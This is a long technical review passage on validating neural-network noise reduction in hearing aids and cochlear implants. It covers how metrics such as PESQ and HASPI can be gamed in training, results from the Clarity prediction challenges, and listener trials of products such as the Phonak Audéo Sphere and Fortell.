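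HASPI, the Hearing-Aid Speech Perception Index, is the only one of the four metrics that accounts for the listener's hearing. It requires an audiogram, a chart of the faintest tones the person can hear at each frequency. *Modeling Multi-Level Hearing Loss for Speech Intelligibility Prediction* (Zhou, Mawalim and Unoki, 2025) outlines the current version. A bank of filters imitates the inner ear, a compression stage imitates its response to loudness, and the software extracts an envelope from each band. The software uses the audiogram to set how much to weaken each band and widen the filters, since damaged ears are worse at separating neighbouring frequencies. HASPI then correlates the clean and processed envelopes across bands and time, and keeps the better ear's score.

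To turn the result into a percentage of words, the Clarity Project's *Baseline system*, which a British research programme on hearing aids supplies to entrants in its competitions, adds an S-shaped curve:

ŷ = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(H − b)))

H is the HASPI value, and the project chose a and b to fit the results of real listeners.

HASPI can detect when a frequency band has become too quiet for the listener to hear, which STOI cannot. But HASPI gives the same score to two people with the same audiogram, even though they often understand different amounts of speech in noise. It also averages over the sentence, so its score changes only slightly when processing deletes a brief sound.

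### Training a network to please PESQ

A metric can work well on ordinary recordings and still give high scores to absurd ones. *The PESQetarian*, an early and extreme demonstration of this, trained copies of a network with about 30 million parameters on a public collection of speech mixed with noise. It trained one copy to minimise squared error and another, also called the PESQetarian, only to maximise PESQ.

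| Recording | PESQ | POLQA | SI-SDR | ESTOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy speech, unprocessed | 1.97 | 3.11 | 8.4 dB | 0.79 |
| Network trained on squared error | 2.78 | 3.87 | 18.8 dB | 0.87 |
| PESQetarian | 3.82 | 1.46 | −19.8 dB | 0.84 |

A PESQ of 3.82 would have been state of the art on this collection at the time. Ten audio experts rated ten clips from 0 to 100 without knowing which model had produced each version. They gave the PESQetarian the lowest ratings, below the unprocessed noisy clips, probably because it added high-pitched artefacts. They rated the squared-error network highest among the processed versions, although its PESQ was a full point lower than the PESQetarian's.

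The problem showed up in the POLQA and SI-SDR scores, but not in those from ESTOI, an extended version of STOI. The PESQetarian's output scored higher on ESTOI than the noisy speech did, so a developer who checked only PESQ and ESTOI would have seen two improvements. The ESTOI scores may still reflect intelligibility accurately, since a speech recogniser made about as many mistakes on the PESQetarian's output as on the noisy speech, but ESTOI doesn't measure how unpleasant the output is.

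To find loopholes in PESQ, the researchers trained a third copy of the network to raise the score while distorting the waveform as much as possible. It learned to put a very loud click at the start of each recording. The researchers then tried this without a network, changing only the first sample of each noisy recording to the value 666. The average PESQ rose from 1.97 to 3.46, which would have ranked fourth on a public leaderboard in June 2024.

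The click works because PESQ estimates a recording's level from the sum of its squared samples. One enormous sample dominates the sum, so PESQ gets the level of everything else wrong and badly underestimates the disturbances. The click itself isn't penalised because PESQ fades each frame in from zero, which removes the first sample. A more robust level estimate stopped the click from working in a modified version of PESQ, whose scores otherwise correlated closely with the original's (r = 0.97). But the PESQetarian had not used the click, and its high-pitched artefacts exploited some other weakness.

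The researchers also showed that the weakness lies in the metric and not in neural networks. They took six noisy recordings and used an optimisation procedure to adjust the individual audio samples over 25,000 steps to raise PESQ. They held the first and last few hundred samples fixed to rule out the click. PESQ rose from 1.91 to 3.76, but POLQA, SI-SDR and ESTOI all got worse, and some of the noise became louder.

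Developers rarely train on PESQ alone, so the follow-up by de Oliveira and colleagues tested the usual practice of adding PESQ as one term in a larger loss. They used three existing versions of a published model, with no PESQ term, a moderate weight on it and a high weight. They tested these on recordings from the same collection as the training data (matched) and from a different, harder collection (mismatched). Twelve audio experts listened to pairs of clips on headphones in a soundproof booth, without knowing their source, and chose the clip with the better overall quality.

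| Weight on PESQ | PESQ, matched / mismatched | SI-SDR, matched / mismatched | Preference strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.91 / 1.85 | 19.4 / 12.7 dB | 0.534 |
| Moderate | 3.56 / 2.26 | 13.2 / 7.9 dB | 0.371 |
| High | 3.73 / 2.32 | 7.7 / 3.2 dB | 0.095 |

The preference strengths come from a Bradley-Terry model, which turns the results of many paired comparisons into one ranking. The chance that one version beats another is its strength divided by the sum of both strengths. The version without PESQ would therefore beat the moderate-weight one in 0.534 / (0.534 + 0.371), or 59%, of comparisons, and the high-weight one in 85%. PESQ scores put the three versions in the opposite order on both sets of recordings.

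With a moderate weight on PESQ, listeners liked the result about as much as the version without PESQ on familiar material, but they preferred the version without it on mismatched recordings. De Oliveira and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a second system, which is trained against a small network that imitates PESQ. Listeners again preferred the version without the extra term (p = 0.03). On mismatched recordings, the term slightly lowered the PESQ score, from 2.21 to 2.16. The network imitating PESQ had been trained on a small collection and was inaccurate outside it.

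Checking PESQ against other metrics helps only if they are independent of it. Many papers also report COVL, a composite score for overall quality that combines PESQ with two other measures. De Oliveira and colleagues calculated that PESQ supplies 91% of the variance in the weighted sum behind COVL, so a high COVL score adds little evidence to a high PESQ score. PESQ's share was 59% in the composite for speech distortion and 69% in the one for background noise.

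The listeners in both experiments were audio experts rather than hearing-aid users. They judged quality, and neither experiment measured how many words they understood. The clips had not passed through a hearing aid's amplification either. The finding that a network can learn in training to raise a score in ways listeners dislike still applies to hearing aids. Listeners in both studies could hear that something was wrong, but they might have given better ratings to a network that cleanly deleted a consonant.

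### How well metrics predict people with hearing loss

The Clarity Project has run three competitions to predict how many words people with hearing loss understand in processed speech. The speech comes from separate contests in which teams build noise-reducing hearing-aid software. Listeners with hearing loss repeat the processed sentences, and the organisers count the correct words. Prediction entrants receive the processed audio and information about each listener's hearing, and predict the percentage of words the listener repeated correctly.

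Predictions are scored by root mean squared error (RMSE), in percentage points, and by their correlation with actual results. The leaderboards of the first two challenges and the organisers' summary of the third, *The 3rd Clarity Prediction Challenge* (Barker, Akeroyd and colleagues, 2025), show steady but modest gains over the baselines. HASPI was the baseline in the second and third challenges.

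| Challenge | Baseline: error, correlation | Best entry: error, correlation |
|---|---|---|
| First (2022), familiar processing | 28.5, 0.62 | 22.5, 0.79 |
| First (2022), unfamiliar processing | 36.5, 0.53 | 23.5, 0.76 |
| Second (2023) | 28.7, 0.70 | 25.1, 0.78 |
| Third (2025) | 29.5, 0.70 | 25.0, 0.80 |

In the first challenge, a hearing-aid system was "unfamiliar" if the predictor's training data included no examples from it. The baseline's error on unfamiliar systems was 36.5 points, slightly higher than the 36.2 points for an entry called "Prior", which was evidently a constant guess. Anyone validating a new noise reducer faces the same problem, since the metric's training data won't have included its processing either.

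The third challenge was the most realistic, with moving scenes, real background noise and signals measured from hearing aids. It had 33 listeners and 7,674 recordings in the final test (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Leveraging Multiple Speech Enhancers for Non-Intrusive Intelligibility Prediction for Hearing-Impaired Listeners*). The winning system feeds the clean and processed speech into large speech-recognition networks and compares the internal activity that the two recordings produce (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025, *Intrusive Intelligibility Prediction with ASR Encoders*).

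Later work has barely lowered the error. *Frame-Aligned Fusion of Canary and WavLM for Non-Intrusive Intelligibility Prediction* (Nakazawa, 2026) describes a system that matched the winner without using the clean recording. The system in *Word-Level Modeling with Alignment-Aware Acoustic Fusion for Text-Assisted Intelligibility Prediction* (Nakazawa, 2026) is given the words the talker said, and it reduced the error to 24.4 points. It was least accurate for people with moderately severe hearing loss, with an error of 28.3 points compared with 23.0 for mild loss. The moderately severe group also supplied the least data.

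An error of 25 points is about two words in an eight-word sentence. Much of it is chance that no metric could predict. If a listener has a 63% chance of getting each of eight words right, independently, a metric that predicts exactly 63% will still miss the sentence score by about 17 points, because √(0.63 × 0.37 / 8) ≈ 0.17. These chance errors average out when an evaluator scores a device on hundreds of sentences.

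A metric that systematically favours one type of processing is a bigger problem, because testing more sentences doesn't remove the bias. The Clarity Project published HASPI values and listeners' results for ten systems in its second contest for noise-reducing software. Across all ten, the correlation between the two was about 0.9. The system with the highest HASPI (0.966) also did best with listeners, who understood 91.5% of the words. But the systems ranked third and fourth by HASPI had nearly equal scores, 0.784 and 0.775, while listeners understood 52.8% of the words with the third and 69.4% with the fourth. Entrants had a reason to tune for HASPI because the contest had a prize for the highest score, but one such pair isn't enough evidence that tuning caused the mismatch.

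A high overall correlation can also hide weak performance on any single device. The version of Nakazawa's system that works without the clean recording had a correlation of 0.80 over the whole test set, but the correlation within each of the nine hearing-aid systems averaged only 0.66. Part of the overall figure thus comes from telling good hearing-aid systems from bad ones. An evaluator who wants to know in which situations one particular aid loses speech should expect a correlation closer to 0.66.

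Learned predictors also lose accuracy on new material. Cao and colleagues trained a predictor on the third challenge's data and tested it on an unrelated set of recordings, where its error was 31.5 points. The same design trained on recordings from the unrelated set had an error of 26.1 points. Adding artificially joined pairs of clips to the training data closed more than half of this gap. The exact figures are uncertain because the unrelated set's test recordings came from only three listeners. Many such data sets have fewer than 30 listeners, according to *Unveiling the Best Practices for Applying Speech Foundation Models* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2025).

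### Ratings of 83 commercial products

HearAdvisor, an independent laboratory that publishes hearing-aid scores for consumers, has much more data, but of a different kind. *A Large-Scale Database and Predictive Model of Listener-Rated Ease of Speech Understanding* (Sabin, Taddei and Bailey, 2026) describes recordings of 83 products on a dummy head, in 72 scenes built from real background sound. Visitors to the company's website who reported hearing loss took off their aids and listened through headphones or loudspeakers. They heard six unlabelled recordings of the same scene at a time and rated how easy the speech was to understand on a five-point scale.

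Two of the six were decoys, one made to sound good and one made to sound bad. The researchers discarded any session in which the listener did not rate the good decoy at least one point higher than the bad one. After this and other exclusions, 104,298 of 151,608 ratings remained.

| Scenes | HASPI | Learned metric | Agreement between listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.83 | 0.92 | – |
| Loud | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
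| Quiet | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.85 |

The first two columns of figures are correlations with the average ratings. The learned metric runs the aid's output and the clean speech through part of a speech recogniser, and a small network converts the difference between the two results into a rating. Sabin and colleagues tested it on products that were not in its training data. In loud scenes it agreed with the ratings as closely as two random halves of the listeners agreed with each other, so a better score is not possible on these data.

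The comparison is a little unfair to HASPI, as Sabin and colleagues acknowledge, because HASPI predicts the number of words understood and these listeners rated ease. The distinction matters even more for validation, because a rating of ease is only a perceptual proxy for understanding the words correctly. Someone who clearly hears "cat" when the talker said "cats" may well rate the speech as very easy to understand, and a metric that predicts the rating perfectly would then give the misheard speech a high score.

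Sabin and colleagues checked how their metric responds to controlled changes. The predicted rating fell when they reduced the amplification of high frequencies, and in loud scenes it rose when they turned down the noise. But they left the speech intact, as an ideal noise reducer would, so they did not test whether the rating would fall if a network removed pieces of speech.

The test setting also limits the results. Every aid was set for the same standard hearing loss, moderate and sloping towards the high frequencies, regardless of the listener's own hearing. The listeners volunteered, used their own equipment and set the volume by ear. The large sample probably evens out some of this, and the range of products is wider than in any of the Clarity challenges. The data are good evidence of how easy potential buyers find commercial aids to listen to, but they include no measurements of what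 the listeners understood.

### Why a better predictor can fail as a training target

A correlation of 0.92 on the study's recordings does not show that developers should train on the new metrics instead of PESQ. No manufacturer had trained any of the 83 products against HearAdvisor's new metric, and doing so would produce a different sort of recording, for which the correlation might not hold.

Suppose that a metric M is the sum of the real benefit B and an error E:

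M = B + E

On a varied collection of existing products, the error E may be small and more or less random, so the metric M tracks the real benefit B closely. Training changes the output in whatever way raises M, and the loss function doesn't distinguish gains in B from gains in E. Early in training, removing obvious noise may be the easiest way to raise M, and B rises too. Later, B becomes harder to raise. If raising B by another 0.1 points would take a large change to the network, but adding a faint whistle would raise E by 0.5 points, the network learns to add the whistle.

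Making a metric more accurate on average may not remove its largest errors, which are the ones a model learns to exploit when trained to maximise that metric. The click exploits such an error in PESQ, which tracks listeners' ratings tolerably well on telephone calls, but those calls don't start with a sample hundreds of times larger than the rest. Metrics that are neural networks can have the same problem. *The PESQetarian* cites concurrent work that found similar behaviour with DNSMOS, a network that rates speech without a clean reference.

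The risk of a misleading score also depends on how heavily the developer optimizes for it. Diehl and colleagues used a network trained on listeners' ratings only to choose among candidate designs, and the chosen design did help hearing-impaired people understand speech. Picking the best of a few dozen finished networks gives far fewer chances to hit on a large error in the score than adjusting millions of parameters thousands of times. The risk returns if a company repeats the selection for years using the same score.

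A metric that made perfect predictions would still be a poor training target if it predicted the wrong thing. For example, a network trained on perfect predictions of listening ease would not be penalized for removing a consonant if listeners didn't notice it was missing.

### Using the scores in a validation

As a first precaution, developers should keep at least one metric out of both training and model selection. It must also be a different kind of metric from the one in the loss. For a model trained on PESQ, COVL would not be a useful check, but SI-SDR would be, since the PESQetarian's failure was immediately clear from its SI-SDR. An outside evaluator should ask the manufacturer which scores it used in development and give those scores little weight. If the manufacturer won't answer, the evaluator can use several metrics that work differently, such as one that compares waveforms, one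 that compares envelopes and one that models hearing loss.

Each metric is worth testing on deliberately damaged recordings before anyone relies on it. An evaluator can cut the final consonants out of clean sentences, run the metric and see how far the score falls. If the score barely changes, a good score for the device is no evidence that the device preserved those consonants. The Clarity Project provides free code for HASPI, as well as the recordings and listener responses from its third challenge, published as the *3rd Clarity Prediction Challenge (CPC3) dataset for hearing aid speech intelligibility prediction* (2025).

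The test recordings should contain voices, noises and rooms that were not in the network's training data, because results on familiar material can be misleading. In one contest, the Clarity Project used HASPI to score noise-reducing systems on simulated scenes and on real recordings. One entry scored above the baseline on the simulated scenes (0.286 versus 0.266) but well below it on the real recordings (0.126 versus 0.176).

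When metrics disagree, the report on the device should show all of them, not just the ones that improved. In the 2026 experiment, PESQ rose while SI-SDR fell by more than 11 dB, and the listeners' results agreed with SI-SDR. That won't always happen, because SI-SDR can also drop for harmless reasons, but a disagreement this large is a reason to listen to the recordings before going further. Averages should come with the results for each noise type and for the lowest-scoring sentences, since a network that deletes speech only occasionally will hardly change the mean.

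Finally, people with hearing loss have to confirm the result in a listening test, where they repeat what they hear. Metrics can cut twenty candidate designs to three or four, which saves a lot of time in the sound booth, but they can't show which of the remaining designs is best when those designs are close. A developer who used HASPI to choose between the two neighbouring systems in the Clarity contest would have picked the one with which listeners understood 17 fewer words per hundred.

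## Testing AI noise reduction with hearing-aid users

A computed intelligibility metric can rise even when listeners understand less. *An Intelligent Directionality System for Hearing Aids Incorporating Deep Neural Networks* (Marquardt, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of several speech-enhancement algorithms. ESTOI predicted better intelligibility, but in the researchers' tests, listeners recognised fewer words in the processed recordings than in the unprocessed noisy ones.

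In the basic trial, hearing-aid users repeat sentences heard in noise, with the AI feature on and off, and a tester counts the words they get right. The same feature can look very helpful or nearly useless depending on what it is compared with, the noise used and how the aid is fitted.

### What to compare the feature with

The cleanest comparison uses one hearing aid with the same amplification and microphones, and only turns the network on or off. But Schroeer and colleagues point out that the noise-reduction feature in the Phonak Audéo Sphere removes what the network identifies as noise and then amplifies the remaining speech. Even in this comparison, some of the benefit could therefore come from louder speech, which a volume control would also provide. Matching the amplification in quiet may not rule this out if the extra amplification comes on only in noise.

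Beating the "off" setting is also an easy test, since most aids already have directional microphones. These combine signals from two microphones about a centimetre apart so that sound from some directions partly cancels, which engineers call forming a beam. Older noise reduction is easier to beat than directional microphones. A review of studies from 2000 to 2017, cited by Folkeard and colleagues, found that it did not significantly improve speech understanding, with or without directional microphones. A good trial of a network therefore has at least four settings: neither feature, the beam alone, the network alone, and both.

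Marquardt's study shows how much the comparator matters. The researchers, most of whom work for the manufacturer Starkey, tested a network that steers the microphone beam rather than masking noise, with thirteen users in two scenes. With speech from the side, users could tolerate 1.4 dB more noise than with Starkey's older directional system. With speech in front and another talker behind, the advantage was 4.7 dB, but the comparator was a microphone setting that picks up sound from all directions. The 4.7 dB therefore includes whatever benefit an ordinary forward-facing beam would have provided.

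Some trials compare the new aid with a rival product. This comparison is useful to a buyer, but the two products also differ in amplification, microphones and fit, so the result is weak evidence about the noise-reduction network.

### Noise, direction and fit

Trials mostly use steady noise (a hiss with the same average spectrum as speech) or babble (a mixture of voices). Babble is harder for a network that has learned to separate speech from noise, because the noise is also speech. A trial that uses only steady noise will probably overstate the benefit in a restaurant. Of the 46 studies in the review by Hanegan and colleagues, 27 tested babble or competing voices, 26 tested steady noise, 16 tested changing real-world sound, and only nine tested sudden noises such as bangs.

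The SNR limits how much improvement a test can show. Someone who already understands 95% of the words can gain at most 5 points, which is called a ceiling effect. *Reduced listening effort with adaptive binaural beamforming in realistic noisy environments* describes a test of directional microphones at two noise levels. The microphones added 5.1% at the level where people understood about 80% of the words, and 2.5% at the level where they understood about 95%. Very strong noise can also hide a benefit, because people may give up before the feature can help them.

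Many trials avoid ceiling effects by adjusting the speech level until the user gets half the words right, then reporting the SNR. This speech reception threshold, used in Marquardt's trial, is a sensitive measure, but few people would stay in a conversation where they missed half the words. It also doesn't show what the feature does at easier SNRs, where a network might remove speech the user would otherwise have understood. A registered trial listed by TrialX tests every noise-reduction mode at several SNRs, from easy to hard, which takes longer but could reveal such harm.

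The positions of the speech and noise sources can favour one hearing-aid feature over another. A forward beam works best with speech in front and noise behind. If speech and noise come from the same loudspeaker, the beam can't separate them, so any gain must come from other processing. Saoji, Sheikh and colleagues (2024) used this single-loudspeaker arrangement with 10 patients in *How Does Deep Neural Network-Based Noise Reduction in Hearing Aids*. It isolates the network's effect well but is unlike a dinner table, where voices come from several directions.

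An open earpiece weakens noise reduction because it lets unprocessed noise into the ear canal. Suppose 1 unit of noise energy arrives through the opening and 1 unit through the loudspeaker. If the network cuts the loudspeaker noise by 10 dB, to 0.1 units, the total falls from 2 units to 1.1, a reduction of only 2.6 dB. Schroeer and Marquardt both used closed fittings, where the processing can have the greatest effect, so their results may not hold for people who wear open ones. Sonova, Phonak's parent company, has completed a trial of open, vented and closed earpieces with 19 users, described in *Venting Effects on Speech Performance*.

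### Blinding, outcomes and sample size

Users who know that the new feature is on may rate it higher, so a trial should hide the setting from them and, ideally, from the tester. Hiding it completely is difficult because users can hear strong noise reduction. In the experiment by Schroeer and colleagues, 24 users listened to an audiobook in noise at −2 dB SNR. The software switched the noise-reduction network on after the noise had reached full strength, so listeners could presumably hear the background drop. They rated listening as less effortful with the network on. Activity in a muscle behind the ear, which the researchers were studying as a possible sign of effort, did not differ significantly between the two settings.

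Listeners' expectations affect their ratings more easily than their word scores, but physical measures can't simply replace ratings. In *Effects of Digital Noise Reduction Processing on Subjective and Objective (Pupillometry) Assays*, Sarangi, Johnson and Bidelman (2025) played sentences through a conventional noise reducer to 11 young adults with normal hearing. As the noise reduction increased from off to medium, the listeners reported less effort, but their pupils widened, which usually indicates more effort. The two measures did not correlate. Anyone who claims that a feature "reduces listening effort" therefore needs to specify how effort was measured.

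Word scores come closest to measuring what users want from a hearing aid, but they depend on the test material. In "She has two cats", a listener can infer the final "s" from "two" even if the network has deleted it. Isolated words or nonsense syllables remove that help. A record of which sounds listeners get wrong would distinguish a network that repeatedly deletes quiet consonants from one that causes scattered errors, which a total score can't do.

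Chance also limits the precision of small trials. Suppose each score comes from 50 words and a user has a 70% chance of getting each one right. The score will typically be off by √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50), or about 6.5 percentage points. The difference between two settings will typically be off by √2 times as much, or about 9 points. Averaging over 20 people reduces this to 9/√20, or about 2 points, so the trial can measure the average difference to within roughly 4 points.

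The same trial can't identify which users a feature harms. If 18 users gain 5 points and two lose 10, the average is a gain of 3.5 points. The two losses could be due to chance, and the tester would have to retest those users to find out.

### A trial of the Phonak Audéo Sphere

The 20 participants in Folkeard and colleagues' trial were experienced hearing-aid users aged 63 to 86, with mild to moderately severe hearing loss. Three wore open earpieces, ten vented and seven closed. They sat in a sound booth with a loudspeaker on each of four sides. One loudspeaker played a woman reading short passages, and the other three played noise at an SNR of 0 dB. The noise was either babble from six talkers, two per loudspeaker, or steady noise.

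Each person listened with the speech coming from the front and from the side of the better ear, turning between the two, in either order. Four programs, two noises and two directions gave 16 combinations, and each score was out of 50 key words. The programs came in random order, and the participants did not know which one was on. The researchers evidently did, because they switched the programs themselves.

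The table shows the two most important comparisons. Differences are in rationalised arcsine units, which are close to percentage points for mid-range scores but spread out scores near 0% and 100%.

| Speech and noise | Network alone, compared with no processing | Network + beam, compared with older noise reduction + beam |
|---|---|---|
| Front, babble | No significant difference | No significant difference |
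| Front, steady noise | No significant gain reported | 11.5 higher (p = 0.01) |
| Side, babble | No significant difference | 11.9 higher (p = 0.007) |
| Side, steady noise | No significant difference | No significant difference |

In babble with speech in front, the situation closest to a conversation across a restaurant table, the two programs with a microphone beam raised scores by an average of 25% over the two without one. Replacing older noise reduction with the network made no significant difference. Folkeard and colleagues suggest that the network may have treated intelligible pieces of babble as the speech it was meant to keep, but they had no moment-by-moment record of its behaviour to check this.

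The network performed best in steady noise from the same positions. The combination of network and beam scored 20.3 units above no processing and 10.9 above the network alone, so the network alone scored about 9 units above no processing, a gain large enough to matter to a user. The paper reports no significant difference between the network alone and no processing, but that doesn't mean the network had no effect. The trial was probably too small to settle the question after correction for many comparisons.

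In babble with speech from the side, some of the 11.9-unit gap between the older program and the network program may be harm from the older program's beam rather than help from the network. The older program combined four microphones across both ears, while the network program used only the two on each aid, and a beam that focuses forward can turn down a talker at the side. Neither program with a beam differed significantly from no processing in this condition. Folkeard and colleagues list the difference in beams as a limitation, which also affects the comparison with speech in front. A fifth program, with the newer beam and the network off, would have separated the effect of the beam from that of the network.

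In steady noise from the side, average scores were between 89% and 95% in all four programs, which may have left too little room for improvement to show any benefit.

The ratings partly differed from the word scores. In steady noise, the network alone improved rated clarity by 1.3 points on a ten-point scale and reduced rated effort by 0.9 points on a seven-point scale, compared with no processing. In babble, it did not significantly improve either rating. The gains in steady noise may reflect a real benefit that didn't show up in word scores because they were already near their maximum. The speech may also have sounded cleaner without being easier to understand.

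Folkeard and colleagues also examined what predicted people's overall impression of the sound. They found much stronger evidence of a link with clarity than with words understood. The coefficient for clarity was 28 times its standard error, compared with about 3 times for words understood. So a developer who tuned a hearing aid for overall impression would be tuning mainly for clarity, which is a perceptual proxy.

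Sonova staff in Switzerland and Canada co-wrote the paper, and the trial tested Sonova's own product. The paper reports the unfavourable babble result, so selective reporting is less of a worry than in a typical marketing study. But the trial wasn't designed to detect small deletions. Participants heard connected sentences and knew the topic in advance, so they could have filled in many missing sounds.

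### Where the computed prediction differed

Ashkanichenarlogh and several of the same researchers had already tested this processor on a manikin. They varied the SNR, the type of noise (including the babble and steady noise used in the later trial), the severity of hearing loss and the venting of the earpiece, and scored the recordings with HASPI. According to Folkeard and colleagues' summary, the program with both the network and a microphone beam scored higher than conventional processing in every type of noise when the SNR was 0 or 5 dB and the room had moderate echo.

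When speech came from in front, the listeners' results matched the prediction for steady noise but not for babble. This may be because HASPI does not account for a listener who follows the wrong voice. The room was also different, and a test with 20 people could have missed a modest improvement. The mismatch is a reason to retest the aid in babble with more people, but it does not prove that HASPI was wrong.

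### From laboratory gains to competing products

Researchers had shown large benefits from neural networks before manufacturers could fit the networks into hearing aids. The system by Diehl and colleagues, for example, ran on a laptop. *Deep learning-based denoising streamed from mobile phones improves speech-in-noise understanding* describes a phone version that also did well in live conversations. It delayed the sound by 65 to 75 milliseconds, however, which is far too long for a hearing aid. Hanegan and colleagues' review lists gains of 46 to 65 percentage points from work by Healy and others. These experiments showed that removing noise can help people with hearing loss, but a product needs its own trial because its network has to be smaller and faster.

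Manufacturers now publish such trials, and their own products tend to perform best. Signia (2026) reports that 26 participants understood up to 21% more words with its new aid than with two premium aids that use DNN noise reduction. The 21% figure is the most favourable result, so the typical advantage is smaller.

Fortell, a US start-up, began selling its hearing aid in December 2025. The aid's network separates voices by direction as well as by sound, and its Front Voices mode removes talkers the wearer isn't facing. According to ClearHealthCosts' *Fortell hearing aids* (2026), the company ran a randomised, double-blind trial in which 30 hearing-aid users compared it with the Phonak Sphere, set to maximum directionality and noise reduction. Consultants from NYU Langone, a New York medical centre, supervised the trial. In HHTM's *Inside Fortell’s Push Into the Prescription Hearing Aid Market*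 (2026), co-founder Cole Morris says that every participant did better with Fortell, and that users understood speech equally well at an SNR 9 dB worse than with the Sphere, which is about eight times as much noise energy.

A difference that large is unlikely to be chance, but it is unclear how far it applies beyond the test. The speech came from the front and competing voices from elsewhere, which is the situation Front Voices is designed for. Mario Svirsky, one of the consultants, told ClearHealthCosts that this configuration was particularly good for showing the aid's advantages. Svirsky expected the aid to keep an advantage with noise directly to the sides, but said this would need testing.

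Fortell's other study asked 20 people to compare recordings of its aid with recordings of five leading aids and choose which was easier to understand. Nineteen preferred Fortell to all five, and the other participant had one tie. The result supports the claim that the difference is obvious, but the study measured perceived ease, not how many words participants understood.

One of the two studies appeared in the *International Journal of Audiology* in 2026, but sources differ on which one. Slides by Morris (2026) from the *HLAA Research Symposium* list the word-recognition trial as published there and the preference study as still in review. A HearingTracker digest instead gives the journal reference for the preference study.

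HearAdvisor, the outside laboratory that collected the ratings of 83 products, tested a Fortell prototype and found that it performed better in noise than any aid the lab had measured before. HearAdvisor's co-founder, Abram Bailey, wanted to do more testing before quantifying the difference.

Trial results also become outdated when the software changes. Fortell has since released a second version of its AI. HHTM's *Fortell Introduces AI 2.0 Hearing Aid Update with Improved Speech-in-Noise Performance* reports that the company compared the two versions on SNR, HASPI, PESQ and STOI, and that the update scored better in all 16 comparisons. According to HearingTracker, the recordings were made with a manikin in 80 scenes, and Fortell says that none of the audio was in the new version's training data. But these scores are computed rather than measured in listeners, and a 9 dB gain measured in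 people using the first version doesn't necessarily apply to the second.

### Sounds the user should not lose

Networks that keep speech and remove everything else treat a smoke alarm, a bicycle bell or a boiling kettle as noise. Removing these sounds is correct by the training score but may be wrong for the user, which makes it an optimization artefact. A word-recognition test can't detect this because it contains no such sounds. It can even improve users' ratings. Folkeard and colleagues asked participants how aware they were of the background noise and counted less awareness as better, but they acknowledge that they did not ask whether participants preferred it.

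A direct test would play alarms, traffic and footsteps at different levels while the user follows a conversation, and find the faintest level at which the user notices each one. Marquardt and colleagues came fairly close to this by measuring how audible environmental sounds were and how loud two-syllable words from behind and to one side had to be for users to detect them. Starkey's spatial-awareness mode improved audibility in three of four conditions and lowered the detection threshold for the words by 2.4 dB. However, the mode is designed to take over when the network detects no conversation, not when a user is talking to someone as a car approaches.

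Hearing aids may also suppress a second talker for a similar reason. A forward beam makes second talkers quieter, and Fortell's Front Voices is meant to remove them. Co-founder Matt de Jonge told ClearHealthCosts that "it literally eliminates people", which is why the wearer has to switch it on by hand. Fortell's default AI mode keeps voices from all directions. De Jonge and Morris also described cases where Front Voices is the wrong choice or may disappoint, such as talking to someone beside the wearer at a bar, or when a loud stranger is standing behind the person the wearer is facing.

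A tester could measure this loss by having two or three people in different positions take turns speaking without warning, and counting the words the user catches at the start of each turn. Existing tests cover parts of this setup. Folkeard and colleagues placed speech at the side, but participants knew where it would come from. Phonak had 27 users listen in food-court noise to a recorded dialogue between a woman and a man, with one voice 60 degrees to each side. That part of the study collected ratings, which don't show whether anyone missed the beginning of a reply.

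Damage to spatial cues is harder for users to describe. People locate a sound partly by its difference in level between the ears. For example, a voice on the left might be 10 dB louder in the left ear. If the two aids process sound independently, as the Phonak Sphere's networks do, the left aid's mask might turn the voice down by 6 dB while the right aid's leaves it unchanged. The difference then shrinks to 4 dB and the voice seems to move towards the middle, so the listener may turn the wrong way even if they understand every word.

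Researchers measure these effects in hearing aids in general by asking people to point to the source of a sound, say whether it came from in front or behind, or rate whether it seems to be out in the room or inside the head. *The Effect of Head Movements on Front-Back Discrimination and Sound Externalization* notes that aids can make location judgements worse even for people with normal hearing, partly because of where the microphones sit. The Acoustical Society of America's *Locating Sounds in the World with Over-the-Counter Hearing Aids* describes an experiment in which every over-the-counter aid tested disrupted spatial perception in some way. To find how much of the disruption the network causes, a trial would have to run the same tests on one aid with the network on and off. The trials by Folkeard, Schroeer and Fortell did not include location tests.

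### Testing in daily life

Only one study in Hanegan and colleagues' review tested an AI model in daily life. It used ecological momentary assessment, in which a phone prompts people several times a day to describe where they are and how well they are hearing. Their answers don't depend on memory and show which situations cause trouble. The review's search ended in August 2025, so it misses newer work such as Phonak's *Spheric Speech Clarity can help adolescents hear in the real world*, which describes a study of 19 participants that Vanderbilt University ran outside the laboratory in collaboration with the company.

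Ratings collected in daily life also hit a ceiling, because people give high ratings wherever listening is easy. *Reasons for ceiling ratings in real-life evaluations of hearing aids* notes that earlier studies found significant effects when the contrast between devices was large. If someone answers six prompts a day for four weeks, or 168 in all, and is in a loud place for one prompt in ten, only about 17 answers are useful, or eight or nine each with the network on and off. Averaging all 168 would obscure the difference between the two settings, because most of the answers would come from quiet rooms.

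The aids could help solve this because, as Folkeard and colleagues note, they have used machine learning to classify their surroundings for more than two decades. A trial could prompt wearers only when the aid detects speech in loud noise, and switch the network on or off at random from day to day without telling them. This would fairly estimate whether wearers report hearing better in the places where they need help. It would reveal much less about sounds the network deletes, since wearers can't report an alarm or a remark they never heard.

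## Validating AI processing for cochlear implants

A noise-reduction network's success in hearing aids is only weak evidence that it will help implant users. A hearing aid plays the cleaned sound into a damaged but working ear, while an implant reduces it to a few streams of electrical pulses, so the same error can do more harm in an implant. Most computed metrics were also designed for acoustic hearing.

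### How electrical hearing changes the test

An implant transmits far less detail than a healthy ear. With ACE, only about 8 of the 22 electrodes are active in each cycle. *Modelling speech reception thresholds and their improvements due to spatial noise reduction* describes a typical setup in which each channel runs at 900 pulses per second. Current from one electrode also spreads to nerve fibres near its neighbours, so users have fewer independent channels than electrodes. If processing removes one cue to a consonant, an implant user has fewer others with which to identify it.

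Energy is also scarce, and a neural network has to share the processor's small power supply. *Clinical evaluation of cochlear implant sound coding* explains that sending only the strongest bands reduces energy consumption, which matters because small processors need small power supplies.

Users also differ widely. *Deep learning restores speech intelligibility in multi-talker interference for cochlear implant users* (Borjigin, Kokkinakis and colleagues, 2024) tested 13 adults with MED-EL implants, whose scores in quiet ranged from 48% to 93% of words. Age, years of implant use, number of active electrodes and the other traits tested did not predict who gained most from noise reduction, although 13 people are too few to rule out a link. An average gain is therefore a poor guide to how much any one user will benefit, and a trial should report each person's scores.

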